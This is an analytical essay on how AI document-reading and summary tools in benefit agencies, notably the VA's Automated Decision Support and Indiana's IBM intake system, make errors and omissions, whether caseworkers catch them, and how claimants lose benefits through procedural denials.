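Scores can differ widely between documents even within one programme. Munim and colleagues tested their model on index pages from 15 villages. It scored 98.6 percent on the fields in the middle-ranked village but 81.7 percent in the worst. The worst village had only 18 pages, so its exact score is unreliable, but the overall score of 95 percent would not have revealed the problem there.

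The best-measured difference in clerks' errors is the racial gap in underpayments that Compton and colleagues found. Young and colleagues found more agency errors where more claimants were looking for work in a new occupation, which can trigger extra eligibility rules. Both differences arose before agencies used current models to read documents. The new software could narrow them, since it doesn't meet the claimant and has no discretion to treat her worse. It could also widen them if the groups that already suffer more errors send documents that are harder to read.

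Some people's documents are likely to be harder for software to read. Claimants without a computer may fill in forms by hand, and in Michigan 49 percent of the forms came on paper. Those with old phones may send darker or blurrier pictures. Informal workers may have only a handwritten note from an employer, with no standard layout. They are also more likely to have gaps in official records, such as Brazil's register of social security contributions, so the agency has less to check the note against.

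People with several jobs face a greater risk even if the software reads everyone's documents equally well, because they submit more documents. The best result on payslips is about 97 percent of fields correct. At that rate, if errors are independent, a worker whose slips contain 20 fields has a 46 percent chance of at least one error. If a second job doubles the number of fields, the chance rises to 71 percent. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the worker with two jobs has more chances of a harmful one.

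Staff told GSA's Public Benefits Studio that they struggled with multi-part names and non-English characters. The Studio then trained its prototype on unusual names and non-English characters, and credits this training with the 14 percent improvement in accuracy. This suggests such names had been a source of errors, but the Studio didn't report accuracy by type of name. Software can also read names correctly but fail to match them to one person, such as when a woman's pay stub has her married name and her birth certificate has her maiden name.

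### The missing test

An agency could answer much of these two questions with its own files. It would draw a random sample of applications, including ones it had refused, and keep every original page and photograph. Two people would independently record the correct value of each field, and a third would resolve their disagreements. The agency's clerks and its software would then process the same documents without seeing the answers. For each error, the agency would note whether the value was wrong, missing, invented or in the wrong file, and whether the error would raise, lower or end the benefit. It would report the results by document type, language and number of employers, and, where the law allows, by race and disability.

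A basic test comparing clerks with software wouldn't need to be very large. If clerks got 2 percent of fields wrong and the software 1 percent, a test in which each read about 2,300 fields, or fewer than 80 applications with 30 fields each, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A real test would need more because errors tend to cluster, and comparing groups of claimants would require enough applications from each group.

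No benefit agency appears to have published a test comparing software's errors with clerks'. The state auditors who already check payments and refusals in SNAP and unemployment insurance could establish the correct values for such a test. If case records showed which values came from software and which a clerk had typed or changed, those audits could start to show whether software or clerks make more of the errors.

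## Do caseworkers catch what the software gets wrong?

Even frequent software errors would do little harm if a person caught them before deciding the claim. The VA answers its critics by pointing to human review. Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*. Orifici was referring only to disability claims, and the VA Office of Inspector General found that automation has handled some survivors' claims from beginning to end.

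The software's errors can do harm even when a trained employee decides the case. To prevent that harm, the employee must be able to see the error and have both the time and a reason to look for it.

### What the caseworker sees

Checking works well when the original is next to the software's reading, as it was for the operators who checked drafts of the Bangladeshi land records. But each index page they checked had just two content fields, and they could see both.

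A veteran's file can run to thousands of pages, and the VA employee starts from a digest of it. Margarita Devlin told the April hearing that staff see "this piece has been satisfied" on their screens, according to Government Executive. If the software misreads a date of service, the employee can check it against the original record, but if it misses a cardiologist's letter, the digest has no entry to check. The employee would find the letter only by going through the full file, which is the work the digest is meant to save.

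When staff catch misread fields more often than omissions, omissions make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose software makes 600 errors in 10,000 claims, half of them misread fields and half omissions. Staff catch 80 percent of the misread fields but only 20 percent of the omissions. They correct 300 errors in total, so the agency can truthfully say that human review halves the error rate. But 240 of the 300 errors left are omissions, the kind of error that leads an agency to ask people like Denise for papers they have already sent.

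### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine's output. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students missed it about 41 percent of the time, whereas students without an aid missed the same events only about 3 percent of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

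The first result is more worrying for document intake. The students with the aid could see the same instruments as everyone else, but they had stopped looking at them closely. A caseworker with a tidy summary is in a similar position, but she also has to open another file to see what the software left out.

Students in a simulator work under very different conditions from officials with a caseload, and later experiments were more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the advice. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefit scandal,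 which may have made them unusually wary. Every participant also had a warning sign, so the results provide little evidence about omissions, which give the caseworker no sign that anything is wrong.

Officials sometimes trust software too little as well. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined cases between April and September 2024 in which staff at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the VA that handles claims, overrode warnings and calculator results in the VA's rating software. An estimated 9,900 of these overrides were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification, and they led to unnecessary medical exams and wrong payments. The rating software is separate from the system that summarises evidence, but these findings show that letting staff overrule software only helps if they can tell when it is wrong.

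### When there is no time to look

Even without AI, a trained person's check can become a formality when it is rushed. In July 2024, the VA's inspector general received a complaint that a senior employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. Someone who approves 300 in an eight-hour shift has about a minute and a half for each. The inspector general's resulting report, *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), attributed the problem to weak supervision. Quality reviewers had looked at less than 1 percent of the employee's work, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

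This was an extreme case, but ordinary production targets have a similar effect. The War Horse reports that some of the most experienced lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals now have to draft an average of four decisions a week, up from three, which leaves them a quarter less time for each. Kate Kovarovic, who left the board in January 2026 partly because of the higher quotas, said that exhausted lawyers would miss things in the files. The VA replied that the change reflects what its most experienced lawyers can do.

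Summaries and quotas can reinforce each other. Once managers see that staff with summaries finish faster, they may set targets that assume everyone uses the summary and nobody rereads the file. The VA could have concluded from its tests that staff finish faster with its tool. One component saved an average of 10 minutes per claim and another saved 70, according to Gatti (2024), *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably*, a slide presentation by the acting head of the VA's automation office.

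### How Automated Decision Support prepares a claim

According to Gatti's slides, software reads the packet that the veteran mailed or uploaded, matches it to a person and sets up the right type of claim, all before a VA employee sees the claim. By April 2024 the software had processed more than 10 million packets.

Automated Decision Support then checks whether the claim is suitable for further automation. It leaves a claim to staff if, for example, the VA has already denied the veteran's claim for the same condition, the file lacks military medical records, or the condition needs a specialist team. These exclusions keep some of the hardest cases away from the tool.

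For the remaining claims, the tool collects records from VA hospitals and the veteran's electronic folder, including typed and handwritten documents. It searches them for diagnoses, symptoms and treatments that matter under the rating rules, and lists its findings, arranged by relevance and date, in what VA staff call a summary sheet.

Finally, the tool checks whether the evidence it has found meets the threshold for that condition. If it does, the tool marks the claim ready for decision and sends it to a rater, the employee who sets the veteran's disability percentage, which determines the monthly payment. If it doesn't, the tool orders a medical exam.

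Although a person makes the final decision, the software has already made some smaller ones. If it misses a hospital record that would have settled the claim, the veteran may have to attend an unnecessary exam. If it counts weak evidence as sufficient, the rater may decide the claim without an exam the veteran needs. An experienced rater can still catch either mistake, but she has to question how the claim was routed as well as what is on the sheet.

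### The blood pressure claims

The best evidence on whether raters catch the tool's errors comes from its first months. The VA began in December 2021 with veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and said it had worsened. It chose this condition because the criteria are objective. The software pulled blood pressure readings and medications from the records and put them on a summary sheet.

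*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2023) drew two random samples from the 183 claims completed by September 2022. It compared each sheet with the veteran's records and checked the decision.

| Period | Claims reviewed | Faulty summary sheets | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to May 2022 | 30 of 97 | 11 | 8 |
| June to September 2022 | 30 of 86 | 17 | 8 |
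| Both | 60 of 183 | 28 (47%) | 16 (27%) |

The sheets missed blood pressure readings and medications, repeated evidence, and included false readings. One sheet listed a reading from 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented several of his blood oxygen levels as blood pressure. The software also couldn't search all the relevant systems, such as a viewer that combines records from the VA, the Defense Department and private doctors.

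Another veteran's sheet had an error that was harder to spot than a reading from 1902, because the sheet looked normal. It showed two readings from the same day, one of them high enough for a larger payment. A third reading from that day, too low for the larger payment, was in his treatment records but missing from the sheet. Raters are supposed to use the predominant reading, meaning the most common level. This rater seems to have used only the two readings on the sheet, and increased the veteran's rating although only one of the three readings supported it. The omission helped this veteran, but the same failure could just as easily leave out a high reading and deny a veteran an increase.

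Every sheet carried a note that it didn't cover all the sources and that raters had to check the rest themselves. Raters told the investigators that they still risked deciding a claim from the sheet alone. They also found the sheets less useful than expected because they had to verify the contents.

The inspector general blamed the 16 wrong decisions mainly on confusing instructions rather than bad sheets. In December 2021, a leader of the project told staff by email that a single blood pressure reading could be enough. But the VA's manual called for three readings in a disability exam, and a later medical opinion held that one wasn't sufficient. In one case, a rater refused an increase based on a single reading when he should have ordered an exam first. VA reviewers later examined 35 automated cases decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correction.

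Raters sometimes reached the right decision despite a faulty sheet. Even if all 16 wrong decisions involved faulty sheets, at least 12 of the 28 faulty sheets led to a correct decision. Some of those raters may have caught the mistake, and in other cases it may not have mattered. Each sample had eight wrong decisions, even though the number of faulty sheets rose from 11 in the first to 17 in the second, but samples this small could produce that rise by chance.

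The review had no comparison group of claims processed in the usual way. Only 73 percent of these single-issue decisions were correct, while the VA's general accuracy rate for individual medical issues was then close to 97 percent. That gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of 60, but the sheets, the bad instructions and stricter checking by the investigators could all have contributed to it. The review shows that many decisions were wrong even with a trained person involved, but not how many of those errors the software caused.

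### The reviewers who found nothing wrong

An agency also needs to know whether its own quality checks would reveal a failing tool, and the VA's checks didn't in this project. Its internal reviewers examined 167 of the 183 claims and reported that the summary sheets were 100 percent accurate, including sheets the inspector general had found faulty. The project's leaders already knew of problems with the sheets but didn't question the result. A contractor then looked at 37 sheets and found errors on all of them.

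The leaders couldn't explain the difference, though one suggested that the reviewers knew too little about automation. Some reviewers may also have confirmed what was on each sheet without looking for what was missing. That kind of check, like the rater's, would not catch omissions.

Routine checks on decisions were no better. VA reviewers had examined the decision in only three of the 183 claims, and had found no errors. The VA normally reviews three to five random claims from each rater every month, according to The War Horse. Across the agency, that should be enough to find a widespread fault. If 1,000 raters each have four claims reviewed, a fault in 1 percent of claims would appear in about 40 reviewed files each month. But reviewers will notice it only if they check the original records and note whether the software or the rater made the mistake.

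The VA disputed parts of the report. It said that the investigators had judged a prototype in a controlled setting, without a technologist on their team, and that the office running it was new. These are fair reasons for caution in applying the error rates today. The VA also refused to tie checks on the summary sheet to checks on final decisions, because it saw "no direct link" between the technology and the accuracy of decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose of helping raters decide accurately.

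In late 2022 the VA adopted a plan to test each automated condition in stages, and handed the review of summary sheets to the contractor. In January 2023 it agreed to reprogram the tool to send claims with fewer than three blood pressure readings to an exam. The web page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* lists all four of the report's recommendations as implemented. The recommendation on clear guidance closed in November 2024, and the one on quality checks closed in September 2025. The other two, on the accuracy of the sheets and on measuring speed, closed on 17 December 2025, more than two years after the report.

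Closing a recommendation means that the inspector general is satisfied with the agency's progress, not that anyone has measured again how often the sheets are wrong. By then the tool also covered many other conditions. Blood pressure is recorded as two numbers, so a result for it may not apply to conditions that doctors describe in handwritten paragraphs.

### Better official figures, more complaints

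According to the VA's own reviews, its accuracy rate in the spring of 2026 was about 94 percent for individual medical issues and about 84 percent for whole claims. The rate for individual issues was the highest in two years, up from what the VA says was 90 percent at the end of the Biden administration.

People who work with the claims give a different account. Jason Anderson, a former rater in Idaho, told The War Horse that the tool sped up his work but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to correct it or find what it had missed. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, said his staff check by hand whether the VA has looked at all the evidence. Some of his clients have received letters telling them they used the wrong form when they hadn't. In Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA*, another lawyer, Benjamin Krause, said the agency relies too heavily on AI.

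Members of Congress have heard similar accounts. Representative Maxine Dexter said at the April hearing that advisers who help veterans in her district had the impression that decisions were faster but errors were increasing. In July, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some VA employees were reporting that the claims technology gave incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

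Two press investigations followed. In August, *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) described the case of Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54. The VA refused his claim on the grounds that a doctor had found his illness unrelated to his service, although his doctor had never considered the question. The refusal letter also mentioned medical problems that had nothing to do with him. Rushing concluded that someone had pasted in text from another veteran's letter. If so, the error was probably clerical, and whoever approved the letter missed it. Katz also found that pending higher-level reviews, in which a senior employee looks at a claim again, had doubled since January 2025. In November, Hogan tied mistakes to the automated tool itself.

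These accounts could be accurate even if the official accuracy rate did rise. Lawyers notice the number of claims that go wrong, which can grow while the error rate falls. If an agency decides 100,000 claims a month and gets 18 percent wrong, it makes 18,000 wrong decisions. If a year later it decides 130,000 a month and gets 16 percent wrong, it makes 20,800. The VA's appeals fit this pattern, since Devlin said the total had risen while the rate was steady. More pending reviews could likewise mean more decisions to dispute, or slower work on the reviews.

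The official accuracy trend is equally weak evidence that the tool works. If inexperienced new staff caused the drop in 2022, accuracy would have recovered as they learned the job, even without new software. Hiring then stopped in 2025, which left fewer beginners. Longer hours and pressure for speed should have lowered accuracy. The tool was spreading both while accuracy fell and while it rose. A better test would compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without the tool, in cases with the same condition and difficulty, handled by equally experienced staff.

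The complaints show that the tool still makes mistakes that staff have to correct, and that some probably get through. They don't show that it has made decisions less accurate overall, and the rise in the official rate doesn't show that raters reliably catch the mistakes.

In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, notes that the VA expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and even preliminary decisions. Thomas considers human oversight vital, but warns that these systems are so opaque that users, and even the VA, may struggle to detect errors. At the July hearing, Thomas called for pilots to test whether a tool makes employees' jobs easier, because staff can spend a lot of time correcting AI mistakes. The VA told The War Horse that it had indefinitely paused a project for software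 that would propose a disability rating for a person to approve.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The same problem arises in British asylum claims. The Home Office, which decides them, has used AI to summarise transcripts of interviews in which people explain why they fled. Checkers marked 45 of 203 summaries (22 percent) as failures.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gave a lower figure for its pilot, in which 9 percent of summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The two checks may have used different standards. The evaluation also found that the summaries saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case.

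References to the transcript let an official check a statement without rereading the whole interview, but they only point to what the summary includes. If an applicant described a second arrest and the summary omits it, no reference will lead the official to it. The official may find the account thin, or think the applicant has changed her story when she mentions the arrest again. Asylum decisions often depend on whether officials believe the applicant, so an omission could do more damage here than a missing pay stub, which a claimant can send again.

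### What European law asks of document readers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to help assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias.

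Some software escapes these requirements because it only helps with a decision. Article 6 exempts a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome, and if it fits one of several descriptions. Two of these descriptions are relevant to intake. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, and the Act's preamble gives the examples of sorting incoming documents and turning unstructured data into structured data. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their data to evaluate things like their finances or health.

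A program that copies the gross wage from Denise's pay stub into a form closely resembles the preamble's example of structuring data, and its vendor could argue that it is exempt. But her wage largely determines whether she gets SNAP and how much, so a misread wage could materially influence the outcome. A European agency with the same software could find support in the Act for either position.

The case for an exemption is weaker for a tool like Automated Decision Support. As well as searching files, which sounds preparatory, it selects the evidence a rater sees first and assesses whether there is enough to decide without an exam. If this involves evaluating a person's health, it may count as profiling and lose the exemption.

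Under the Act as passed, the provider first judges whether its system is exempt, and must document its reasons and register the system. Regulators can challenge that judgement. A provider that relies on caseworkers to catch mistakes should therefore have to show that caseworkers catch them, including omissions, though the Act doesn't specify such a test.

The high-risk requirements for benefit systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so agencies and vendors may have until then to settle whether their document-reading software counts as high-risk.

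## Do claimants give up after an error?

When a caseworker misses an intake error, the claimant can still get it corrected, but only if she keeps trying. Denise, whose pay stubs lost their second pages, made a call, uploaded the stubs again and went to the office. Someone who couldn't take half a day off might have given up after getting the letter. It is hard to tell how many people give up, because agency records look much the same for a person who gave up, one who no longer needed the benefit and one who never qualified.

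The best evidence comes from Indiana, where IBM ran much of the welfare intake in some counties between 2007 and 2009. The system used scanners, web forms and call centres rather than AI that reads documents, so its error rates don't apply to current tools. But many documents went missing, and because only some counties had the system, economists could compare them with the rest.

### How a missing paper became a refusal

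In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise the processing of SNAP, TANF and Medicaid claims. Before that, each local caseworker had a fixed list of families, met them in person and guided them through the process. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how IBM replaced this with online applications and call centres, and how about 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to the new centres. Staff there worked through separate tasks from a computerised queue, so a claimant spoke to a different person each time she called. The state still made the final decision on eligibility.

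IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so claimants had to resend documents that the agency held only on paper. According to figures Wu and Meyer take from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, about 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 were lost by early 2009. They present the two numbers as one growing backlog, so some of the "lost" documents may just have been unread, though that made little difference to a claimant whose deadline passed in the meantime.

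The ACLU, which fought the state in court over these refusals, said claimants had to send as many as 20 to 30 documents and that the agency would reject an application if even one was missing. Small rates of loss add up, as misread fields do. If an office loses one document in 100 at random, a claim with 25 documents has a 22 percent chance of losing at least one.

The agency then blamed the claimant for the refusal. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) lists the standard reasons the agency printed on its notices, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The notices didn't name the missing document. A claimant who had sent all 25 documents would be told only that she had failed to cooperate, and would have to guess which one to send again. Call-centre staff were also so far behind that they sometimes recommended a denial early to make their work look punctual.

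The court ruled that these notices violated the constitutional right to due process. It drew on an older decision in which a federal court warned that without stated reasons "many of the mistakes that will inevitably be made will stand uncorrected", because people tend to assume that a government agency has its figures right. The court required Indiana to explain its refusals better, but let it keep refusing food stamps to people who failed to supply documents in time.

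A better explanation helps only if the agency knows what went wrong. The US Supreme Court had earlier accepted less detailed notices when an agency cuts a benefit by accident, since it can't warn people about a mistake it hasn't noticed. The Indiana court didn't apply that exception because the agency had meant to refuse these people, even if some of its information was wrong. By the same reasoning, an agency that closes a case because its software dropped a page would owe the claimant a full explanation. But it could tell Denise only that it had no proof of her gross wage, because it wouldn't know she had already sent it.

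Sheila Perdue, who gave the case its name, did not give up. She had severe hearing loss and couldn't follow her telephone interview. She asked for one in person, but the interviewer refused. She took her papers to a help centre, got no help, and filled in the forms as well as she could. She still lost her food stamps and Medicaid. A fall in enrolment therefore includes both people who stopped trying and people who kept trying and failed.

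### What happened to enrolment

IBM's system reached 12 mostly rural Indiana counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more that May. Those 59 counties, out of 92 in the state, had 48 percent of its caseload. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was working so badly, and ended the contract that December.

Wu and Meyer used welfare records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data. They compared the change in enrolment in the 59 counties with the change in 31 counties that never switched. They left out the two most populous counties as too different from the rest. The difference between the two changes measures the system's effect if enrolment in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The recession makes that assumption a concern, because it was pushing up SNAP enrolment as the system spread. But SNAP enrolment in the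 two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, and their unemployment rates kept moving together afterwards. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle, hardly changed.

A year after the switch, enrolment was 15 percent lower in SNAP, 24 percent lower in TANF and 4 percent lower in Medicaid than in the comparison counties. Based on enrolment just before the rollout, that is roughly 38,000 fewer people in SNAP, 9,000 in TANF and 14,000 in Medicaid, with some people counted in more than one programme. The Medicaid estimate is the least certain. It was no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer accounted for whole regions switching together.

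The table shows how many people joined and left each programme every month, and how the system changed those rates on average over three years.

| Programme | Non-recipients joining each month | Change | Recipients leaving each month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 0.18% | down 0.03 points | 11.0% | up 1.05 points |
| SNAP | 0.85% | down 0.06 points | 5.9% | up 0.74 points |
| Medicaid | 0.52% | down 0.04 points | 3.0% | up 0.04 points, possibly chance |

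The programmes differed mainly in how many recipients left. The system could lose a document at each renewal, and TANF families had to renew every six months and report every change of income in between. SNAP households renewed every six to twelve months, and Medicaid recipients usually once a year.

TANF recipients also tend to be poorer, so they may have coped less well. Wu and Meyer tested this by following about 31,500 people in the switched counties who were receiving all three benefits in September 2007. Over three years, the system reduced this group's enrolment by 10.1 percent in TANF, 4.5 percent in SNAP and 0.5 percent in Medicaid, though the Medicaid fall could be chance. Because the same people were receiving all three benefits, the difference must come largely from the programmes.

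The number of renewals probably explains only part of the difference, since Medicaid recipients also had to renew, yet the number who left barely rose. They may have had more help, because hospitals have a financial reason to keep patients insured. Work requirements starting in 2027 will bring many Medicaid recipients closer to the renewal schedule that SNAP households had in Indiana.

### Why the Medicaid loss lasted

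Four years after the contract ended, the gap in TANF enrolment had closed. SNAP enrolment was still 3 percent lower in the switched counties, though that difference could be due to chance. Medicaid enrolment was 2 percent lower in those counties.

Turnover accounts for part of this pattern. TANF has time limits and most recipients leave within a year, so by 2013 few recipients had dealt with IBM. People stay on Medicaid much longer. If 3 percent leave each month, about 23 percent of any group remain after four years (0.97^48 ≈ 0.23). A 4 percent gap at the end of 2009 would then shrink to about 1 percent by the end of 2013, even if none of the missing people came back. The same calculation for SNAP shrinks a 15 percent gap to less than 1 percent.

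The actual Medicaid gap was about twice what this rough calculation predicts. The estimate may just be imprecise, or people who had been refused may never have learned that Indiana had brought back face-to-face help. Wu and Meyer don't settle which explanation is right. If it's the second, an agency that corrects a faulty intake system also has to contact the people it refused.

### Who dropped out

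Indiana also offers a test of the argument that hassle screens out people with less need. Wu and Meyer looked at tax records from before the switch. Those who joined SNAP under IBM's system had incomes about 9 percent lower than expected from the comparison counties, and were 7 percent more likely to have a disabled person in the household. The people who stayed away must therefore have been better off on average, which is consistent with the argument.

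At renewal, by contrast, IBM's system removed people who needed the help more. Those who left SNAP under the system were about 8 percent poorer than expected and 5 percent more likely to have a disabled household member.

Both results can hold if an obstacle stops both people who have little need for the benefit and people who struggle with the process. Suppose it stops half of each group. If 100 new applicants include 40 who have little need and 10 who struggle, it turns away 20 of the first group and 5 of the second. Most people with little need soon leave SNAP anyway. Among 100 people renewing, perhaps 10 have little need and 40 struggle, so the same obstacle removes 5 of the first group and 20 of the second.

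Renewals may partly explain the result for new applicants. Some people who lost SNAP at renewal applied again, and Wu and Meyer think this explains why the number of people joining soon recovered. These returning applicants would be poorer than most first-time applicants, so they would make the people joining look needier even if the system had deterred nobody. They can't explain the initial fall in the number joining, though, so the system did keep some people out.

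Wu and Meyer conclude that the wrongful refusals fell mostly on needier people. A study of only the people who remained on SNAP would have missed this, because their incomes were about 3 percent lower than expected, which looks like good targeting. Some of the people who dropped off SNAP were probably ineligible, since the share of Indiana's SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national figure. Supporters of payment accuracy could fairly count that as a success, although the overpayment data cover the whole state, including counties that IBM never reached.

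### What Indiana can't separate

Lost documents, missing caseworkers and jammed phone lines all hit these counties at the same time, so the 15 percent fall in SNAP doesn't measure the effect of lost documents alone. A claimant whose pay stub was lost might have fixed the problem if she had still had a caseworker to call.

Two of the study's findings do suggest that having to prove income mattered. The rate of leaving TANF rose by 1.75 points among families with an adult in the case, but didn't rise in cases where only the children received aid, which rarely involve wages. The fall in SNAP was only about half as large in counties with high unemployment, other things being equal. Wu and Meyer suggest that people in the other counties had more earnings to verify. But adults with jobs also had more reasons to call the agency and less time to wait on hold, so difficulty getting through by phone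 could explain some of the pattern.

### Experiments with interviews

Studies of SNAP interviews come closer to isolating a single obstacle. A household usually has to complete an interview with a caseworker when it applies and when it renews. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* (Homonoff 2024) reports the outcomes of applications in Los Angeles County in 2018 and 2019. The county approved 43.5 percent of them. It refused 33.7 percent because the applicant missed the interview and 8.3 percent because proof of income was missing, and it found 6.5 percent ineligible. The applicants refused for missing proof are the closest match to Denise, although the figures don't show how many of them had sent it.

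*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 65,000 SNAP applicants in one county. Some got the usual letter with a fixed interview appointment. Others could also call a new centre and do the interview whenever it suited them. After five days the county had approved 27 percent of the flexible group and 14 percent of the other group. By the deadline on day 30, the flexible group's approval rate was 6 percentage points higher. Many people in the other group then reapplied successfully, but a gap of more than 2 points remained several months later. So roughly a third of the people who missed approval by the deadline because of the fixed appointment were still without SNAP.

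*Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2020) found a similar result in 39,702 SNAP renewals in San Francisco. Staff gave each case on a list the next free interview date in the month, which made the dates close to random. Everyone had to finish by the last day of the month, so a household with an early date had four weeks to fix any problem, while one with a late date had only days. Households with the latest dates were 11 percentage points less likely to renew than those with the earliest, a drop of 22 percent. About three-quarters of the households that lost SNAP because of a late date came back within the year, most of them quickly, and the rest stayed off for at least a year. The average loss was almost $600 in benefits, or $550 in Homonoff's later summary.

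The published version of the study, by Homonoff and Somerville (2021), found that households that lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average participant.

Missed interviews explain only part of the San Francisco result. Households with late interview dates were about 7 percentage points less likely to complete an interview, but 11 points less likely to renew. The remaining gap of about 4 points is probably partly due to people learning at a late interview that a pay stub was missing and having no time to find it. This is a guess, because the researchers had no records of what documents people sent.

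A repeated document request could drive away more people than a missed interview. Someone who misses an interview usually knows what to do next, but Denise thought she had already complied, and sending her stubs again didn't help. On the other hand, sending a photo takes less time than waiting for a call. In the trial described earlier, a phone-friendly document uploader reduced refusals for incomplete information but didn't raise enrolment, so removing a document problem doesn't always get someone onto the programme.

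Delays can hurt a household's finances even if it eventually returns. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, linked SNAP records to credit reports and found that procedural denials increased people's debts and missed payments and lowered their credit scores. More people may soon face such denials. Cook, Cox and East (2026), in *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, found that work requirements raise both procedural denials and denials overall.

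### When the request leads to a phone queue

A confusing letter also leads people to call the agency. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge found that Missouri's SNAP call centres were so congested that the state was violating applicants' right to due process. Nearly half of the state's denials were because applicants hadn't completed an interview. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses records from the lawsuit to model four of the call centres. Callers hung up or were cut off in 54.5 percent of calls. At the two most congested centres, callers who got through had waited an average of 118 and 88 minutes.

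Many SNAP applicants who hang up while waiting for a call centre call back because they need the food, which makes the queue longer. The usual formula for staffing call centres assumes that they don't call back. Other applicants get through, learn that they have to send another document, and call again about a week later. In a model of one centre with about 2,930 calls a day, only about 620 came from people newly seeking benefits. The rest were repeat calls and renewals.

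When a centre has more work than it can handle, the number of people it loses in the model comes down to a simple sum:

people lost per day = new callers − (calls answered × share that settle the claim × share of recipients who never return to renew)

Suppose staff at a call centre answer 1,200 calls a day and 75 percent of them settle the claim, for a total of 900. If two-thirds of recipients later call again to renew, the centre has room for 300 newcomers a day. If 350 newcomers call, 50 never get through. Suppose the intake software then starts dropping pages, and only 60 percent of calls settle the claim because more people have to send something again. The centre now has room for only 240 newcomers, and 110 never get through. Some of them will have sent perfect documents that the software read correctly, but they can't reach staff because other people are calling about lost pages.

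The model explains how intake errors could push out other claimants, but it doesn't measure how many people give up. The court records don't show which callers tried again, so Daw and colleagues had to assume a range of values. Their model also suggests that Missouri could bring waits below two minutes without hiring anyone if it shortened calls by 75 percent or made people renew once a year instead of twice.

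| Obstacle | Effect | Likeness to a repeated document request |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's system in Indiana (Wu and Meyer) | Enrolment down 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid after a year | Includes lost documents, along with much else |
| Fixed interview time in Los Angeles (Giannella and colleagues) | Approvals 6 points lower at day 30 and over 2 points lower months later | Limited, because the applicant knows what to do |
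| Late renewal interview in San Francisco (Homonoff and Somerville) | Renewals 11 points lower, with a quarter of those affected off SNAP for a year | Closer, because it leaves less time to replace a document |
| Overloaded phones in Missouri (Daw and colleagues) | More than half of calls abandoned | Often comes after such a request |

### The Medicaid renewals of 2023 and 2024

States tested people's persistence on a much larger scale in 2023 and 2024, when they rechecked the eligibility of almost everyone on Medicaid after pausing checks during the pandemic. They ended coverage for millions of people on procedural grounds, for example because a form hadn't come back. Not all of these people were eligible claimants who gave up. Some may have ignored the letter because a new job came with health insurance, and others may have done everything the state asked but had their forms sit unread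 in an office.

Wage records can help distinguish people who lost benefits while still eligible from those who no longer qualified. In San Francisco, 85 percent of the households that failed to renew SNAP and stayed off for a full year had wages below the income limit at the time, and 58 percent had no wages at all. Some may have had income that the records didn't cover, but it is unlikely that most had stopped qualifying. A state could check the wages of its former Medicaid recipients in the same way and see how many later returned to the program.

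### A study that would isolate the error

None of this research isolates the effect of an intake error on claimants, but a faulty software update could make that possible. Suppose an update starts dropping the second page of every pay stub on 1 March, and only some employers issue two-page stubs. A researcher could compare claimants who have two-page stubs with those who have one-page stubs, before and after that date, much as Wu and Meyer compared counties. Both groups would face the same caseworkers, phone lines and rules, so if enrolment fell further among people with two-page stubs, the missing pages would be the likely reason. Old case files would also show who was still off the programme a year later.

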